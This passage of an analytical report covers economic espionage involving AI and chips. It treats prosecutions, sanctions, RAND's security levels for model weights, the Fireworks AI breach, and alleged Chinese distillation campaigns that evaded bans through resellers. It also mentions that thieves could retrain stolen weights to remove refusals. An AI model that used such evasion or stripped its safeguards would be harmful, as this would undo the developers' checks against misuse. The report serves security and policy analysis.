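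Pangang also claimed the immunity that foreign states have in American courts. It lost that argument in 2021 because the immunity statute covers only companies in which a foreign state directly holds a majority. The espionage statute also covers companies with weaker ties to a state, so a company can face an espionage charge without qualifying for immunity. The trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason. Liew's conviction stands, but no court will decide whether the company that paid him was guilty.

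Another defendant, the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, was acquitted after a full trial. The government had accused it of economic espionage over data from Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. In 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney, who heard the case without a jury, found that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated the data, according to The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case*. By then the company had been on a Commerce Department blacklist for more than five years. This acquittal is stronger evidence for the defendant than Ding's, because Chesney was not persuaded that Jinhua had taken the data at all.

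### Chip secrets in Taiwan and South Korea

Asian companies have the most advanced chipmaking know-how, and prosecutors in Asia have brought their own cases. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted three former employees of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, over secrets of its 2-nanometre process. One had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. Prosecutors alleged that he obtained the information from former colleagues so that his new employer could improve its etching machines and win more of TSMC's business. In December 2025 they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the offence. Prosecutors used Taiwan's National Security Act, but on these facts the case is industrial rather than economic espionage, because the alleged beneficiary was a private supplier in a friendly country.

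The beneficiary in the South Korean case has closer ties to a state. In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul indicted ten people, including former Samsung staff, over the transfer of Samsung's process for 10-nanometre-class memory chips to CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer with local government investment. They alleged that one engineer had copied out hundreds of process steps by hand, and that CXMT used the material to become the first Chinese company to mass-produce such chips. If the allegation is right, the theft led to a working product because the company hired people who knew how to apply the process. Public investment shows that officials wanted CXMT to succeed, but not that they ordered or knew of the theft.

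### Sanctions and their lower threshold

On 19 October 2026, two months after Ding's partial acquittal, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to him. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists Zhisuan, three limited partnerships and a Beijing investment management company. The other four belong to or are linked with MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake.

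The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. It applies to foreign persons who have "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. It also covers those who gave significant support to the theft, and companies that the culprits own or control. It does not require intent to benefit a foreign government. The president decides whom to sanction, so officials do not have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

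When sanctioning a company, the president must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the Treasury's entry for one of the MiraclePlus funds. The entry blocks the fund's property, forbids all transactions with it except the import of goods, and restricts loans from American banks.

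The government first used the act in February 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools, and its owner. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, had sold the broker eight components of hacking tools that his employer meant only for the United States and its allies. Operation Zero openly advertised to the Russian government, among other customers. Williams pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and was sentenced to 87 months in prison. His case would not appear in a count of convictions under section 1831, although a state was a likely customer for what he took.

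The October sanctions add little to what the trial established about a state link. They are good evidence that American officials regard Zhisuan and its backers as culpable, but none of the targets is a ministry or a state laboratory. The State Department said that Zhisuan had engaged in *or* benefited from theft, which leaves open whether the company ever used a Google document. The statement covers only theft on or after 5 January 2023, which excludes the first seven months of Ding's uploads.

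China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition", promised unspecified "necessary measures" and said the country's AI achievements came from long-term basic research and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. This general denial proves little and does not address the documents on Ding's laptop. But the trial produced no evidence that those documents had contributed to Chinese AI.

### Who ends up in court

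Ding was unusually easy to catch because he advertised his project in public while Google still employed him, and he was in California when the investigators came. A more careful insider might have attracted no attention. An intelligence officer who directs a theft from abroad, or a hacker who carries one out from there, will probably never stand trial in the United States. Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* describes lawsuits and prosecutions as tools that often fall short when the thieves or beneficiaries are overseas. The people who stand trial are therefore mostly insiders living within reach of US authorities, and the most professional state operations are the least likely to end up in court.

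Failure to prove a state link in court does not show that there was none. Prosecutors must prove the link beyond reasonable doubt, while an intelligence analyst may act on a probability, and the best evidence may be in Beijing or too secret to show a court. These limits are a reason to leave the question open in Ding's case, but not to count his theft as the work of a state.

The Justice Department's China Initiative showed the harm prosecutors can do when they treat a Chinese connection as grounds for suspicion. The department launched it in 2018 to prioritise Chinese economic espionage and related threats, but many of the initiative's cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than theft. Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee, was the twelfth professor of Chinese origin or descent to face charges and the first to go to trial,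 according to CSET.

*Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021) reports that the FBI began investigating Hu in 2018 on suspicion of economic espionage and secret membership of the Thousand Talents Plan. The suspicions proved unfounded, but the agents kept investigating until they found a rule that bars NASA from funding collaboration with China. Prosecutors then charged Hu with defrauding NASA by hiding part-time work for a university in Beijing. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him, noting that he had readily told NASA contacts about his Chinese collaborations. By then Hu, a Canadian citizen, had been unable to renew his permission to work in the United States, and his US university had dismissed him.

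Scientists said the damage went well beyond the defendants. The president of the American Physical Society wrote to the attorney general about "careers in ruins" and reported that universities were advising some professors to stop working with Chinese colleagues. In an open letter, 177 Stanford faculty members called for the programme to end.

The department answered that concealed ties were part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything. Supporters of tough enforcement also point to the scale of the losses. Arnold & Porter (2021), a law firm, cites a commission's estimate that intellectual property theft causes losses of $225 billion to $600 billion a year. It agrees that the threat deserves a robust response but doubts that cases like Hu's are the right response. The estimate covers intellectual property theft in general, much of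 which has no state behind it. The department's argument has some force, since Hannas and Chang also describe recruits who keep a post abroad and send information home, but an undisclosed contract is weak evidence that its holder did so.

The department ended the initiative in February 2022 and folded its work into a strategy that also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. Suspicion of unequal treatment has continued. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding with economic espionage if another country had been involved. But he later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. Investigators who look hardest at people with ties to China will find more Chinese cases and overlook others, so China's share of prosecutions does not measure its share of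 thefts.

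## Evidence from security assessments and usage data

To secure its models, a company must plan for more than the kinds of theft that reach court, so it needs an estimate of what different attackers can do. The main public estimate for model weights is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which is based largely on interviews with 32 experts. AI companies also search their customer records for signs that a rival is training on their models' answers.

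### From a spy threat to a planning tool

RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at model weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw or using a stolen password. Others involve bribing an employee, compromising a supplier or breaking into a building. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real organisations. The researchers included a few without public evidence because several experts vouched for them.

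The researchers then divided attackers into five levels of operational capacity, according to the staff, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Typical attacker | Staff and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million |
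| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, years | $1 billion |

An OC5 operation involves a thousand people who have skills years ahead of public knowledge and use infrastructure their state has built over decades. The most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations, but they can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. RAND groups insiders with cybercrime syndicates in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. Linwei Ding belongs in OC3 even though he was clumsy.

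Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is a set of measures meant to stop attackers in the category with the same number, from OC1 to OC5. Experts scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation using it was to succeed against an average technology company. RAND generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. Eight methods scored 1 for all attackers below OC4, so a company needs to defend against them only if it is worried about states as well as criminals.

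SL5 would require an AI company to keep its model's weights on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers of security (SL3 requires two), except when the model is serving users. Nobody would have unsupervised access. The company would make its own hardware and software or get them from an extremely reliable supplier, and staff could not connect an outside device to repair a critical system that failed. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. One obstacle is that customers expect to reach the model over the internet, and the researchers did not think standard products could defend a connected system against a determined and capable state.

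These scores summarise expert opinion rather than measurements. Most experts commented on a minority of the methods, and RAND describes each result as a rough centre of their views. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but not about states. Some thought that SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scores are therefore least certain for states, the attackers who matter most in economic espionage.

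### Why ideas are harder to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method to algorithmic insights with the help of 20 experts. They identified 44 attack vectors and again defined five security levels. Most of the vectors also apply to weights, but six are new, mainly because people can see or talk about an insight. For example, a stranger may read a researcher's screen, or a former employee may talk too freely.

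A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, which rules out many attacks through laptops, but it cannot isolate an idea that its researchers use every day. Weights are also very large, so their theft is easier to notice than the leak of a valuable insight that may take only a few sentences to explain. Workshop participants observed that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak in an overheard phone call. The experts judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, because success depends more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

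Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing a year of algorithmic advances would help a thief about as much as tripling its supply of chips. That would matter a great deal to a country under chip export controls.

The main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest security level, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work on protected insights would end, and some staff might have to live on site. These rules could damage the research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

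The advice is therefore conditional. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would need if it decided to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker, but they take no position on whether it should. Some insights lose their value within weeks, and sharing others may do more good than harm. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights.

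### What companies promise

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. RAND classes syndicates and insiders as OC3, so the first group's commitment corresponds roughly to SL3 and does not cover the state operations at OC4 and OC5.

Even these promises are hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The scores cover all risk management, not just security against theft, and they measure what companies write down, which may differ from what they do. The researchers found many phrases such as "as appropriate",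 and some commitments that had weakened without a clear justification. A California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy. The fines make the promises partly enforceable, but they also give companies a reason to keep them vague.

### The record of stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one or arguably two irreversible leaks, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases the company had already given outsiders access to the model.

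The statement now needs qualifying because of a breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026 intruders used its internal credentials to enter customer accounts. Fireworks at first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that a month later the company disclosed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. 林 describes the models as incomplete weights.

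*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the weights were unfinished and belonged to customers, and that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group. The case therefore falls some way short of a state stealing a leading model. Intruders also reached Fireworks' development machines on 24 October by breaking into an outside cloud provider, an example of the supplier risk on RAND's list. No leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a finished model.

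The record may be short because the most skilled thieves go unnoticed. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Fireworks took a month to discover that criminals had reached its customers' models, and state hackers would probably be harder to detect. But secrecy could explain any lack of evidence, so the possibility of unnoticed theft justifies precautions without showing that a theft has happened.

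The other explanation is that would-be thieves have cheaper options. A company can hire a rival's engineers, download a free model, or subscribe to a paid one and collect its answers. The distillation campaigns that American agencies allege give this explanation some support. A company with a stolen copy of Claude could generate training data on its own chips, with no accounts for Anthropic to block, so a company that keeps using the paid service suggests by doing so that it has no stolen copy. This inference is weaker for governments, because an intelligence agency might keep a stolen model for itself. A company short of chips might also have a stolen copy and still prefer the paid service, which runs on someone else's chips.

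### What the September 2026 advisory alleges

OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a more detailed accusation in a joint advisory that September. They allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, through millions of exchanges with versions of the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

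The agencies describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the origin of requests and evade bans on Chinese users. Teams of developers allegedly shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and software switched to another route when a provider blocked one. Some requests were for the models' chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that leads to an answer.

Developers can check their usage data for signs that someone is collecting their models' answers in bulk. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business would. These patterns are good evidence of bulk collection but weaker evidence of who is responsible, because resellers mix and disguise their customers. The patterns cannot show what happens to the answers afterwards. The developers are also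 commercial rivals of the companies they accuse.

Some details in the advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January. Its updates to both models later that year may explain some of the other entries, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies describe. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These errors do not refute the main allegation, which concerns six companies and many models, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which model contributed to which.

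The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They do not explain the basis for "likely", or say that the government ordered, paid for or helped with the campaigns. A government may know what its companies are doing without taking part, so on this evidence the campaigns are industrial espionage at most. Press reports blurred the distinction between the state and the companies. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) named the country, and CyberScoop reported that distillation was a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, whereas the agencies had called it the core of the companies' model development.

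### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

Distillation is common in AI research, and the agencies call it "legitimate and useful". A developer may, for example, distil its own large model into a smaller, cheaper one. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Breach of contract is the easiest charge to support. The agencies say that the companies' methods of access violated the American developers' terms of use, and anyone who uses a reseller to avoid a ban presumably knows that the ban exists. CyberScoop went further and called the distillation illegal. Trade-secret theft is harder to show because developers sell their models' ordinary answers to the public. Chains of thought that a developer hides from users are better candidates for trade secrets.

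The allegations against MiniMax show how broad the label is. The agencies say that MiniMax distilled several American models and also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software. Using Claude Code this way may break the terms of use, but the tool is designed for writing and checking software.

The contribution of distillation to Chinese models is even less certain. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of requests, like the budgets of Chinese technology programmes, measures effort rather than improvement in the resulting models. Measuring that improvement would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and the advisory reports no such test.

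DeepSeek's costs suggest that distillation only partly explains its success. The agencies call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure omits the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware, and a firm that mostly copied would be unlikely to spend that much. They attribute its success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models. China's commerce ministry, responding to the sanctions over Ding, credited the country's AI achievements to its own basic research.

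Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that capabilities gained through distillation may not last as developers get better at detecting it. That is plausible for a company that depends on a steady supply of new answers. However, a model already trained on such answers keeps what it learned, so better detection would mainly affect its successors. In ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, an analyst named Qian says that American beliefs about China's AI rise increasingly shape policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

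### Why stolen weights matter for safety

Security researchers worry about the misuse of stolen models as well as lost profits. A developer that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. But a thief who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and nobody outside will see how it is used. RAND's researchers point out that running a model costs very little compared with training one. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

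Theft could also make developers less cautious. A company with a lead of several months can use some of that time for testing, but it has less reason to wait if a rival can erase the lead by copying a file. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a security company that may profit from some of the recommendations.

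The most practical objection to SL5 is that it would be expensive and could slow developers down. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A developer that adopted SL5 on its own might lose the lead it was trying to protect. Gekker and colleagues propose that governments share the expense of measures that no single company can justify commercially, which would ease the financial burden but not the loss of speed.

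Others object to secrecy itself because outside scientists can check and improve published methods, and strict compartmentalization would prevent this. The argument is much stronger for insights than for the weights of a dangerous model, since nobody can recall weights once they have spread.

Freely released models pose a harder problem, because guarding the weights of an older model achieves little once a free one can do the same things. Moonshot has published the full weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained it on answers from Claude Fable 5, some of what Anthropic's model could do is already available to anyone with enough chips, without anyone having needed to steal its weights. Closed models are still more capable on average,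 so the safety case for protecting them depends on what they can do that free models cannot, and for how long.
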